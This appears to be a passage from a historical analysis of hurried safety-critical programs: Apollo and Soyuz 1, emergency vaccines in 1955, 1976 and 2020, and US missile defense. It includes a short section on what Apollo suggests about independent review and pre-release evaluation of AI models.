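NASA also met the deadline by dropping test flights. The engineers building the Saturn V had planned to add its stages one at a time, flying the first stage with dummy upper stages. In November 1963 George Mueller, the head of NASA's crewed programs, told them to fly all the stages live from the first launch. This method, called all-up testing, came from missile programs. Phillips had directed the Minuteman missile program, and Mueller had worked on the missile for a contractor, according to a profile of Phillips by DVIDS, the US military's media service.

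Flying a rocket with dummy upper stages provides no information about the real ones, so most of the testing remains even after a successful flight. In all-up testing, all the stages are real from the first flight. A first-stage failure then destroys expensive upper stages, but nobody dies if there is no crew. NASA also fired each stage on a ground stand before flying it. The third stage had already flown on a smaller rocket, so only the first two stages flew for the first time in 1967.

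After an almost perfect first flight, the Saturn V had several failures on its second, Apollo 6, in April 1968. The rocket shook violently along its length, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine failed to restart. Engineers traced the engine trouble to thin fuel lines that vibrated until they broke. In ground tests, frost had formed on the lines and damped the vibration, but no frost forms in a vacuum. The engineers strengthened the lines, found a way to reduce the shaking, and tested both repairs on the ground.

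In January 1968 NASA still planned to fly the third Saturn V without a crew, but after Apollo 6 it decided to put astronauts on it. The lunar module would not be ready for its first crewed test by December, so in August Low proposed sending Apollo 8 to the Moon without it. American intelligence also suggested that the Soviets might soon send people around the Moon.

| Original plan | What NASA did | Safeguards it kept |
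|---|---|---|
| Add the Saturn V's stages one flight at a time | Flew all three live on the first launch | No crew; ground firing of each stage |
| Fly a third Saturn V without a crew | Put a crew on the third | Ground tests of the repairs |
| Test the lunar module near Earth before sending a crew to the Moon | Sent Apollo 8 to the Moon without one | Apollo 7 had to succeed first; crew could turn back |
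| Test the lunar module in high Earth orbit | Dropped the flight | Tests in low Earth orbit and then near the Moon |

Managers waited until November to make the final decision on Apollo 8, after Apollo 7 had spent 11 days in orbit and fired its main engine eight times. The Apollo 8 crew checked the spacecraft in Earth orbit before leaving for the Moon. If its main engine had failed on the way there, the spacecraft would still have swung around the Moon and headed back to Earth.

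But once the crew entered lunar orbit, they depended on that one engine to leave. Later missions carried a lunar module with its own engine, oxygen and power, which kept the crew of Apollo 13 alive after a tank exploded in 1970. The same explosion on Apollo 8 would have killed the crew. NASA had given up an important safeguard to save time, and Apollo 8's success does not show that the risk was small.

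### Soyuz 1

The Soviet Union launched no crews between March 1965 and April 1967, while NASA flew ten crewed Gemini missions. The new Soviet spacecraft, Soyuz, was years late. Sergei Korolev, who had led the design bureau since 1946, died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over. The bureau planned an ambitious first crewed mission for Soyuz. Komarov would launch alone in Soyuz 1, three men would follow in Soyuz 2, and two of them would spacewalk across to his ship.

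Three attempts to test the Soyuz spacecraft without a crew had gone badly before Soyuz 1. In November 1966 the first spacecraft failed to orient itself for its return and was not recovered intact. In December an explosion destroyed the launch pad of the second. In February 1967 the third came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake. The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, which draws on flight transcripts and participants' diaries, describes a cardinal rule of the period that required one fully successful flight without a crew before a crewed one. Most of the designers still recommended launching Soyuz 1 with Vladimir Komarov aboard.

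They had political reasons to hurry. May Day was approaching, and 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Leonid Brezhnev and Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party official who oversaw the space program, wanted a flight. Mishin later complained of constant pressure from above but denied that it had led to errors.

On April 14, nine days before the launch, technical managers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. The Space Review's account relies partly on Mishin's published diary, so the figure is fairly credible, but it does not show how many anomalies were serious or remained at launch. Large numbers of open problems were also common. For example, inspectors had filed 152 discrepancy reports on the Apollo 1 module by late September 1966.

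A more dramatic story comes from *Starman*, a 1998 biography of Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space and Komarov's backup. In the book's account, Gagarin and a group of engineers listed 203 faults in a memo that officials suppressed, and Komarov knew he would die but flew because Gagarin would have been sent if he refused. The story depends heavily on one former KGB officer. Historians consider it grossly inaccurate, according to Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*. Defending the book in SpaceNews, its authors conceded that it probably contained mistakes but maintained that political pressure had rushed the engineering, a claim that the better evidence supports.

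Soyuz 1 reached orbit on April 23, but one of its two solar panels failed to open. Two of the systems Komarov needed to point the spacecraft also failed. Controllers canceled Soyuz 2 and told him to come home. He managed to steer the ship back into the atmosphere the next day.

A small parachute then opened, but it could not pull the main one out of its container. The official investigators blamed air pressure. The cabin was at sea-level pressure and the open container held thin air from outside, so the cabin air squeezed the container's walls inward and jammed the parachute. The backup parachute came out but tangled with the small one, which was still attached. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometers per hour.

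Some engineers said instead that factory workers had baked the heat shield without covering the parachute containers, which left the containers' walls rough and sticky. RussianSpaceWeb reports that Konstantin Feoktistov, a leading Soyuz designer, doubted this because the production records did not support it. Either fault would probably have affected Soyuz 2 as well.

Four drop tests had not revealed the problem. Neither had the earlier launches, because only one capsule had come down under parachutes, and the hole in its heat shield had equalized the pressure. The managers decided against another uncrewed flight, which was the test most likely to reveal the fault.

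### Who could refuse a launch

A State Commission of officers, officials and designers decided whether to launch Soyuz 1. As with the R-16 missile, many of those who judged its safety were also responsible for getting it flown. At least three senior officials objected at different stages, and majorities overruled them. One objector, Ivan Prudnikov, wanted more tests of the heat shield, but none of the three had thought of the parachute. A veto might still have saved Komarov by allowing time for another test flight.

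The commission did better with Soyuz 2, which it cancelled. Before Soyuz 1 launched, the designers had named two faults in that ship that would cancel the second flight, and one of them, too little power from the solar panels, occurred. Two of the Soyuz 2 cosmonauts complained that the commission was being too cautious. But the decision probably saved lives, and setting the conditions beforehand made it easier to reach.

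American astronauts could refuse to board, but that gave them little protection from a danger they had not noticed. Formal reviews had failed too. In October 1966 a board of senior managers certified the Apollo 1 module's design as flightworthy, provided that workers resolved a list of open problems. The new safety offices improved the reviews, but program managers still made most of the final decisions.

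Apollo's larger advantage was outside scrutiny. Congress could question Webb in public and withhold money. Before the fire, it had not used these powers well, partly because NASA had not told it about the Phillips review. Afterward, senators made NASA explain its failures, and some said publicly that they would accept a landing after 1969. In Moscow, by contrast, Ustinov set up and directed the investigation of a flight he had promoted.

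### Apollo as a model for AI developers

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay, cites Apollo as proof that strict safety helps a program win a race. It responds to the AI company Anthropic's description of some of its security goals as "moonshot R&D projects". The essay proposes that an independent body be able to halt AI development between stages, and that outside evaluators get at least 60 business days to test a powerful new model. It also objects to letting a model help build its own tests, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug software for evaluating that model.

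The essay's history is less reliable than its proposals. NASA dropped at least two planned test flights and sent a crew to the Moon on a rocket whose previous flight had gone wrong, although the essay says Apollo skipped no step. The essay also says the Soviets did not pause, but they waited 18 months after Komarov's death before sending up another cosmonaut. In that time they redesigned the parachute container and flew several Soyuz spacecraft without crews.

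The Soviet Moon program failed for other reasons, including a late start, rivalry between designers and problems with the N1 rocket. Like the Saturn V, the N1 flew with all its stages live, but engineers had never fired its complete first stage on the ground. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. The comparison therefore supports keeping ground tests when cutting flight tests, rather than refusing every shortcut.

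Apollo does support some of the essay's recommendations. NASA's inspectors caught defects that the contractor had missed, which is a reason to have outsiders test AI models. NASA also required Apollo 7 to succeed before Apollo 8 could go to the Moon, a condition similar to the proposed reviews between stages. But the Apollo 1 module had passed its reviews with a list of unfinished work, so a review needs conditions that managers cannot postpone.

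NASA's pause after the Apollo 1 fire is harder to copy. NASA stopped only after three people had died, while an AI developer would need to stop before a catastrophe. NASA also had a strong lead in crewed flight, and missing its deadline would mainly have hurt national prestige. Because the lunar module and the rocket were late anyway, much of the pause added little delay to the program. An AI company with a finished model and a competitor a few weeks behind would lose more by waiting.

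## Emergency vaccines in 1955, 1976 and 2020

Astronauts and missile crews knew that their work was dangerous, but a vaccine goes to millions of healthy people, many of them children. If a hurried program misses a fault, the vaccine can hurt people who might never have caught the disease. The US government has hurried several vaccines anyway. In 1955 it licensed a polio vaccine within hours of the trial results. In 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole country against a strain of flu that soon disappeared. In 2020 it paid companies to make COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked.

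### Killing poliovirus with formaldehyde

Polio paralyzed about 21,000 Americans in 1952, the country's worst year for the disease. The virologist Jonas Salk developed a vaccine from killed poliovirus of all three types. Manufacturers grew live virus in monkey kidney cells, filtered out the remains of the cells and kept the virus in dilute formaldehyde for days to kill it. Too much formaldehyde would damage the virus so badly that the vaccine gave no immunity, while too little would leave some virus alive.

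Salk thought live virus would disappear at a steady rate, so manufacturers could calculate when a batch would be safe. In an invented example, a batch starts with ten million live particles per milliliter, and formaldehyde destroys 90 percent of the remaining particles every twelve hours. After three and a half days, one live particle is left per milliliter. After seven days, one is left per ten million milliliters. A dose was one milliliter, so one dose in ten million would be dangerous.

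No practical test could detect so little live virus. Even if a batch had one live particle per liter, a 50-milliliter test would have only about a 5 percent chance of detecting it, and 100 liters would contain about 100 dangerous doses. Safety therefore depended on the virus continuing to die at the predicted rate after it became too scarce to measure. The Swedish virologist Sven Gard had already found that the last of the virus died more slowly than Salk expected. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) explains that manufacturers, too, had fairly often found live virus after the treatment should have killed it all.

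The faulty vaccine came from Cutter Laboratories, a family company in Berkeley, California. According to Time, government investigators ruled out contamination after manufacture and concluded that formaldehyde had not killed all the virus, but they could not establish exactly why. Paul Offit, a physician and historian of the accident, blames poor filtration, which left cell debris that shielded some of the virus. Cutter had switched to glass filters, a change that seemed trivial. *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history by the American Association of Immunologists, also attributes the failure to the debris and reports that 120,000 doses contained live virus.

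### Licensed the same day

A large field trial in 1954 had much stricter safeguards than the vaccination program that followed. Before any batch could be given to children, the manufacturer, Salk and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control each had to test it, and a committee had to approve it. Two of the first six batches failed the government's tests, and two more failed the manufacturers' own. The committee postponed the trial for four weeks, until ten more batches had passed and Salk had given factory-made vaccine to about 7,500 children. About half a million children then received the vaccine in the trial, all of it from the two largest producers.

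The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity behind the trial, also paid for production before it knew whether the vaccine worked. In August 1954 it ordered up to 27 million milliliters from five companies to keep them in production while they waited for the results. A preservative was weakening the vaccine, so the companies later had to throw away several million doses, which wasted money but hurt nobody.

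On April 12, 1955, the epidemiologist Thomas Francis announced that the polio vaccine had proved safe and effective. That same day, consultants met and unanimously recommended licensing it, and the health secretary licensed six manufacturers. The Laboratory of Biologics Control released the first 13 lots within two days. The laboratory had been receiving samples and records since January, so the speed was less reckless than it sounds.

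The more dangerous change was the end of testing by three laboratories. The government's staff completed tissue culture tests, which look for virus growing in living cells, on only about half the lots before releasing them, and monkey tests on six. They released most lots after reading the manufacturer's records. This needed no waiver because it was the normal procedure for vaccines and similar products. But the procedure depended on reliable manufacturing, and the companies submitted records only for lots they wanted to sell. The records of a company that had thrown away a third of its lots because they contained live virus would therefore look the same as those of a company that had never had a failure.

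Bernice Eddy, a government scientist who tested vaccines at the Laboratory of Biologics Control, reportedly saw the danger in time. According to Infinite Women's *Bernice Eddy*, she found in August 1954 that three of six Cutter samples had paralyzed monkeys, and told William Workman, the head of the laboratory. The consultants who recommended licensing apparently never heard about this result, and the Public Health Service's detailed calendar of events does not mention it. Cutter submitted its first commercial lots only in 1955, so Eddy had probably tested earlier lots, but her result was still a good reason to test every later one from Cutter.

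### What the Cutter vaccine did

The Public Health Service learned of a paralyzed child in Chicago on April 25, and of five sick children in California the next day. All had received Cutter vaccine. Paralysis tended to begin in the injected arm, which is less common in natural polio. On April 27 Leonard Scheele, the surgeon general, asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and within an hour the company had told its distributors to do so.

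*The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955) counted 204 polio cases and 11 deaths linked to the vaccine. Only 79 of the patients had been vaccinated. Vaccinated children had passed the virus to the other 125, of whom 105 were relatives and 20 were other contacts. *A Summary of Data on Cases of Poliomyelitis* (Nathanson and Hall, 1955) classified 158 of the cases as paralytic. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributed over 250 cases to the vaccine. DocsTeach, a National Archives website, gives 164 people paralyzed and 10 dead, and estimates that 200,000 people caught the virus, most of whom did not become seriously ill.

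The risk varied widely between lots. Nathanson and Hall's tables link 98 of the 204 cases to a single production lot, which supplied about 73,000 of the 405,000 Cutter injections. Another lot supplied 34,000 injections and caused no known cases. Testing a few lots thoroughly would therefore have revealed little about the rest.

Scheele acted within two days of the first report, but too late for most of the victims. Of the 194 cases for which Nathanson and Hall had a vaccination date, 170 came from injections given before April 24. Paralysis usually took a week or more to appear, and by then thousands of other children had received vaccine from the same lots.

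### The suspension and the new tests

At the end of April, a group of experts advised Scheele that vaccination with the other companies' products could continue. A smaller group met a week later and saw the manufacturers' full records for the first time, including those for rejected lots. It suggested withholding further injections until scientists could inspect the plants. On May 7 Scheele recommended suspending the whole program.

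Inspectors visited the companies one at a time, and the government cleared the first vaccine for use again on May 13. New rules issued later that month required manufacturers to test larger samples at two critical points in the process and to test the vaccine again after bottling it. The government began receiving samples of every batch and stationed scientists in the plants. It also moved vaccine control from a research institute to a larger, separate division. The new system was not fully independent, since Salk sat on the committee that advised on releasing his own vaccine.

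The new tests seem to have worked, since Langmuir and colleagues found no suspicious lots among those released under them. They had also suspected one earlier lot from another company, Wyeth, although laboratories never found live virus in it. Two manufacturers with long records of success had trouble producing consistent vaccine that spring, so Cutter was not the only company with an unreliable process.

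The delay also did harm. By late August only 6.5 million children had received the vaccine, instead of the planned 20 million, although shortages would have slowed the program anyway. Early figures from New York State show 20.9 paralytic cases per 100,000 unvaccinated children that year and 4.0 per 100,000 vaccinated children, so going without the vaccine added about 17 cases per 100,000. Among people who received Cutter vaccine, the rate of paralytic polio was about 15 per 100,000. The comparison is rough and omits relatives whom the Cutter recipients infected, but it suggests that a long suspension could have paralyzed more children than the bad vaccine had. Clearing one company at a time was a sensible way to limit both risks.

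Two families sued Cutter. The jury decided the company had not been negligent by the standards of the time, but made it pay $147,300 for breaking an implied promise that its product was fit for use. On appeal, in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories*, Justice Draper found substantial evidence that live virus in the vaccine had caused the children's polio. After this case, vaccine makers and their insurers knew they might have to pay even if they had followed the rules.

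### Swine flu and the missing decision point

In January 1976, flu broke out among Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Most had an ordinary strain, but a few had a swine flu virus that scientists thought resembled the cause of the 1918 pandemic. Harvey Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that one of those few got out of bed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Blood tests suggested that the swine virus had infected about 230 men at the base, but nobody found it spreading anywhere else.

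Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt reconstructed the government's response in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the next health secretary. By their account, little evidence emerged beyond the outbreak at Fort Dix. On March 10, the government's vaccine advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible, but they never publicly said how likely it was. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating everyone. President Gerald Ford announced the program on March 24, and Congress soon provided $135 million.

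Russell Alexander, a public health professor who advised the CDC, wanted to know what new information would change the group's mind, but the group never settled on an answer. Officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until swine flu appeared somewhere else, which would have risked money but not patients. But they worried that flu could cross the country in weeks, while vaccinating everyone would take months. This argument was reasonable in March but became weaker during the Southern Hemisphere's winter flu season, when nobody reported an outbreak of the new strain.

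Congress's auditors concluded in 1977 that health officials should set fixed points for formally reconsidering such programs. Sencer replied that officials had done this, and they did review the program in June and July. But neither review had a stated condition for stopping the program, and after the July review Ford pressed Congress to continue it.

That summer, insurers held up the program by refusing to cover the four manufacturers, partly because courts had made companies pay for vaccine injuries without proof of negligence. The insurers were worried about lawsuits rather than any particular side effect. In August Congress passed a law that made the federal government the defendant in injury claims, while allowing it to recover money from a negligent company. Insurers had been the last outside party able to delay the program, and after the law passed they no longer could. The law also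 let injured people sue the government, and about 4,000 filed claims.

### Forty-five million injections

Vaccination began on October 1. In November doctors in Minnesota reported a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. It can paralyze people for weeks or months. Most patients recover, but some die. More reports followed, and on December 16 the government suspended the program. By then about 45 million people, a fifth of the population, had received the vaccine.

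Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in total. About 30 people who developed the syndrome after vaccination died. The pandemic never came, so the vaccinations brought no benefit.

A bigger trial would not have helped much. If a side effect strikes one person in *N*, researchers need to vaccinate about 3*N* people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. For a risk of one in 100,000, that means 300,000 people. The 1976 trials had several thousand, and a single case would not have proved that the vaccine was the cause, because Guillain-Barré syndrome also occurs in unvaccinated people. Officials found the problem because they were watching for illness during the vaccination program.

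Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) calls the government's reaction overwrought. With hindsight it was, but the decision to prepare was defensible. If there was only a 2 percent chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, roughly as many as the 1957 flu, the expected loss was 2,000 deaths, far more than the vaccine caused. That was reason enough to make the vaccine, but not necessarily to give it to 45 million people before a second outbreak. Officials never properly reconsidered the decision to vaccinate without waiting for one.

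### Operation Warp Speed, phase by phase

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, about four months after scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus. The goal was 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. It supported six vaccines based on three technologies, so that one failure would not stop the effort. Pfizer used its own money to develop a vaccine with BioNTech, but had a federal order for 100 million doses.

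A new vaccine normally goes through animal studies and three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 tests doses and tracks common side effects in a larger one, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease. Most of the comparison comes from GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), which relied partly on the companies' own descriptions of their work. The trial sizes come from the companies' results.

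| Step | Usual practice | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Mostly finished before human trials | At least half the companies started human trials before finishing some of them |
| Move from phase 2 to phase 3 | About 6 months to review data, at one company | 3 weeks at the same company |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand volunteers | About 30,000 to 44,000 in each main US trial |
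| Large-scale production | Mostly after the trials | During the trials |
| Safety follow-up before public use | At least 6 months | Median of 2 months |

The companies developing COVID-19 vaccines shortened some tests. They relied on data from other vaccines made with the same technology instead of completing every animal study for the new one. One company drew on more than ten earlier toxicology studies. Some animal studies were still running in January 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated. Another company did not take the time to find the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might be giving people more than they needed. But every company gathered safety data from a small group before starting a large trial.

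The Phase 3 trials were large, but they finished quickly because the disease was spreading. Researchers gave half the volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, then waited for a fixed number to fall ill, which happened sooner when infections were common. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group developed COVID-19. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent, of cases. In Moderna's trial, the counts were 185 and 11.

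The early trials also had gaps. GAO notes that they mostly left out children, pregnant women and people with certain unstable illnesses, and excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. When vaccination began, dangerous allergic reactions occurred at a rate of about 11 per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. More than 70 percent of these reactions began within 15 minutes, so vaccination sites could protect people by asking them to wait where staff could treat them.

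### Boards that could see the data

Each large trial had a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside scientists and doctors. Neither the volunteers nor the company's researchers should know who has received the vaccine, since knowing could affect how they report symptoms. The board can see who received it and can recommend a halt if too many vaccinated people fall ill. The National Institutes of Health organized a common board for several of the government-supported trials, and Pfizer had its own.

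Two trials stopped that autumn while the boards and regulators investigated. AstraZeneca paused in September after a British volunteer developed a serious neurological illness. Its American trial did not resume until October 23, about six weeks later. Johnson & Johnson paused in October after a 25-year-old man had a blood clot in his brain. Investigators found no clear link to the vaccine, and the trial resumed after eleven days. The clot was probably an early case of the side effect that interrupted the vaccine's use the following April, but one case among more than 20,000 vaccinated people was too little evidence to show this.

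The boards also protected the public from misleading results. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79 percent effective in its American trial. Within hours, the trial's board objected that the company might have used outdated data. AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis two days later, with a figure of 76 percent. The correction was small, but the board could ask for it so quickly only because it had access to the data.

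### The dispute over two months

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize an unlicensed product in an emergency if its likely benefits outweigh its risks. In September 2020 the agency wanted to issue guidance asking vaccine companies to monitor at least half of their phase 3 volunteers for safety problems for at least two months after the last dose. The White House held up the guidance. The two-month standard would make it nearly impossible to authorize a vaccine before the presidential election on November 3, and President Donald Trump called it a political attack.

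On October 6 the FDA published the standard anyway, in papers for its outside advisers, and the White House then let the guidance through. The agency had some protection from pressure. Peter Marks, the official in charge of vaccines, had said publicly that he would resign rather than approve one that had not been shown to be safe and effective. Nine drug companies had promised not to seek approval until phase 3 results supported it. The companies had reason to want a credible regulator, because people would refuse a vaccine they thought had been approved for political reasons.

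The case for waiting rested partly on experience with earlier vaccines. Most side effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination, as most of the Guillain-Barré cases had in 1976. An earlier vaccine had also made a disease worse. In a small 1965 trial of a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, about 65 percent of the vaccinated children caught the virus and 80 percent of those went to hospital, according to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms*. Two of the children died. Researchers therefore needed time to see what happened when vaccinated people caught COVID-19. Some critics wanted the full six months, and statistical studies of drug review deadlines gave them some reason to distrust hurried approvals.

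The rule probably caused only a short delay, though the deaths of more than 1,000 Americans a day from COVID-19 by November were a reason not to wait. Pfizer announced its first results on November 9 and applied for authorization on November 20, once it had enough follow-up data. Without the rule, it could have applied up to eleven days sooner, or somewhat earlier than that if it had kept its earlier plan to examine the data after fewer cases. Factories kept making doses in the meantime, so those held back in November were available in December. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later, and the trials continued.

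### A ruined batch and rare side effects

The worst manufacturing failure was at a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor that made ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021, a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine that would have made up to 15 million doses was contaminated with the virus used in AstraZeneca's. Tests found the problem before any doses reached the public, and the FDA had not yet authorized the plant to supply vaccine. Production stopped in April and resumed in late July. A congressional inquiry later concluded that quality failures at Emergent had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses.

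The plant was short of experienced staff, a common problem in the program. GAO describes a request for 16 Defense Department employees to fill quality control jobs at two vaccine factories. As at Cutter, a hurried manufacturer had made a bad product. This time regulators would not release it based on paperwork, so the losses were limited to money and vaccine supply.

A trial of 44,000 people cannot reliably detect the rarest side effects. On April 13, 2021, the FDA and CDC recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six women developed unusual blood clots together with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. One had died. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, so the known rate was less than one in a million. The ten-day pause gave doctors time to learn that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make this kind worse.

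Some doctors thought the pause would frighten people away from all the vaccines. Demand for Johnson & Johnson's stayed low afterward, though news of the clots might have had the same effect without a pause. The United States had two other vaccines available, so stopping one for ten days delayed relatively few people. By May 2022 the agencies had confirmed 60 cases of clotting, including nine deaths, and the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another.

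The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines occasionally caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men and teenage boys after the second dose. American doctors reported about 106 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17, or roughly one in 9,400. Most patients recovered quickly. By the 3*N* rule, researchers would have needed to vaccinate about 28,000 boys of that age to be fairly sure of seeing at least one case. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, six months after the first authorizations.

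### What the money bought

Two companies told GAO that vaccine trials are normally run in sequence partly to avoid spending money on a vaccine that fails, since each phase is expensive and helps predict whether the next will succeed. Much of the usual waiting therefore protects investors more than patients. The government could remove that waiting by taking over the financial risk, and it accepted that some of the money would be wasted. By August 2021 the FDA had authorized three of the six vaccines, according to GAO. It never authorized AstraZeneca's, although factories had made millions of doses.

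This worked because finished doses could stay in a freezer until the trial ended and be thrown away if the vaccine failed. In 1955 the National Foundation had also bought vaccine early, but the government used much of it without repeating the tests that had protected children in the trial. In 1976 officials had a stockpile and chose to vaccinate people with it rather than keep it in storage.

More money could not have produced the underlying science in a few months. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA, the genetic material in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, since the 1990s. After earlier outbreaks of related viruses, researchers had identified the spike protein on the surface of a coronavirus as a good target and found a way to hold it in the right shape. Johnson & Johnson had already used its technology in an Ebola vaccine. These methods also removed the hazard behind the Cutter accident,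 in which live virus survived the process meant to kill it, because none of the six vaccines required growing the COVID-19 virus. Workers could still contaminate a batch in other ways.

The COVID-19 virus was a fairly easy target, because most people's immune systems could clear it and a vaccine only had to prepare them to do so sooner. Researchers did not have that advantage with HIV. By 2020 they had spent more than three decades and billions of dollars on a vaccine and had tested several candidates in large trials, but none worked well enough to use.

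## American missile defense, fielded before it was tested

COVID-19 vaccine makers produced doses early but stored them until the trials ended. The US military also built its Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD) before it knew whether the system worked, but put it straight into service. GMD is meant to stop a small number of nuclear missiles from a country such as North Korea. It has 44 interceptor rockets in underground silos in Alaska and California. *Missile Defense* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts the cost up to that year at about $53 billion.

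### From launch to collision

An intercontinental missile burns its engines for only a few minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space for most of the flight before falling back into the atmosphere. GMD tries to hit the warhead while it coasts.

Satellites first detect the heat of the missile's engines. Radars on land and at sea then track the warhead, and a command network combines their measurements to predict its path. A crew fires an interceptor, whose booster carries a "kill vehicle" into space. The kill vehicle finds the warhead with its own sensors and uses small thrusters to steer into the warhead's path. It carries no explosives, because the collision is enough to destroy the warhead.

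Recognizing the warhead is a large part of the problem, because it travels with debris from its own rocket and an attacker can add decoys. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

### The 2004 deadline

In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld reported that the United States had underestimated the missile threat. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, the report helped persuade Congress in 1999 to commit the country to a national missile defense. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to start deploying interceptors in 2004.

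Rumsfeld, by then the defense secretary, had already freed the new Missile Defense Agency from many of the Pentagon's usual rules. A major weapons program normally needs an approved baseline of its cost, schedule and expected performance before development begins. If the cost per unit rises too far above the baseline, the Pentagon must tell Congress. The Missile Defense Agency could put off these steps until it handed a system to one of the armed services. This exemption covered a whole agency in advance, while a waiver usually lets one program skip a single rule or test.

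GAO's *Missile Defense* (2014) found that the exemption helped the agency field new systems quickly but hampered oversight. Congress later required the agency to report its own baselines, but GAO found the cost estimates behind them unreliable four years in a row.

Rumsfeld argued that the military should deploy a modest system, learn from operating it and improve it. The country had no other defense against long-range missiles, so a doubtful interceptor seemed better than none. This is a good argument if an attack may come soon and the early version is cheap to fix. The interceptors turned out to be expensive to fix, and North Korea did not successfully test an intercontinental missile until July 2017, though nobody could have known that in 2002.

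The agency met its deadline and put the first interceptors in their silos in the summer of 2004. In tests that December and the following February, the interceptors failed to launch. Mostly Missile Defense (2013), a technical blog, attributes the first failure to a software error in an automatic check and the second to a silo support that did not retract. The interceptor model already deployed in Alaska made its first test flight in December 2005 and first hit a target in September 2006.

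GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2006 report on all the Missile Defense Agency's programs, concluded that time pressure had led the agency to commit to equipment before proving the technology. The agency fielded defenses faster than planned, but it delivered fewer than it had promised, exceeded its $6.7 billion cost goal by about $1 billion, and could not verify how well the defenses worked.

### Twelve hits in twenty tests

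By mid-2013 the agency had tried to hit a mock warhead 16 times and failed eight times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$40-billion missile defense system proves unreliable* (2014). It hit the target in each of the next four tests, for a record of 12 hits in 20 attempts.

| Years | Attempts | Hits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 8 | 5 | Prototypes; some targets had balloon decoys |
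| 2004–2005 | 2 | 0 | Interceptors did not launch |
| 2006–2008 | 3 | 3 | First model in service |
| 2010–2013 | 3 | 0 | Two tests of an upgraded model, one of the first model |
| 2014–2023 | 4 | 4 | Upgraded model and later versions; intercontinental-class targets in 2017 and 2019 |

GMD's overall hit rate of 60 percent is a poor guide to how the system would perform today, because the tests used several versions of the interceptor and were easier than stopping a real attack. In the first successful test, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to the target before the kill vehicle took over. The later tests were also carefully scripted, according to the Los Angeles Times.

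GMD first faced a target comparable to an intercontinental missile in May 2017, after more than twelve years in service. The agency's director, Vice Admiral James Syring, said the test replicated a threat that worried the agency, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors at one intercontinental-class target for the first time, and the test succeeded.

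The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reviewed the year to September 2025 in *Missile Defense System (MDS)*. The review lists no live GMD intercept, only a simulated one. It concludes that GMD has shown it can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures", such as basic decoys, if all the sensors are working. DOT&E also complains that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to show off a new feature rather than to imitate an attack. The agency's tests have included too little variety in decoys, jamming, debris and the number of incoming missiles. In 2024 the agency stopped paying for a computer simulation of the whole network, which DOT&E needs to assess the network fully.

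GAO has been harsher than DOT&E. In early 2016 DOT&E judged GMD capable of stopping a limited attack from North Korea or Iran. Weeks later, GAO concluded that flight tests were "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Missile Shield Still Has Much to Prove* reported. The two offices seem to have disagreed mainly about how much proof to require. DOT&E itself had said for years that it had too little test data to quantify GMD's effectiveness.

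### The interceptor that went into service first

The upgraded kill vehicle, the CE-II, is the clearest case of deployment before testing. In 2004 the agency decided to develop, produce and deploy it at the same time, much as the Air Force had done with its first long-range missiles. It planned the first intercept test for late 2007, but development problems and a shortage of targets delayed the test until January 2010.

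The Missile Defense Agency began putting the new CE-II interceptors in silos in October 2008, 15 months before their first test, according to Mostly Missile Defense's *The Real Reasons for the GMD Testing Delays and Problems* (2013). The CE-II would score above 100 on Glass's measure of concurrency.

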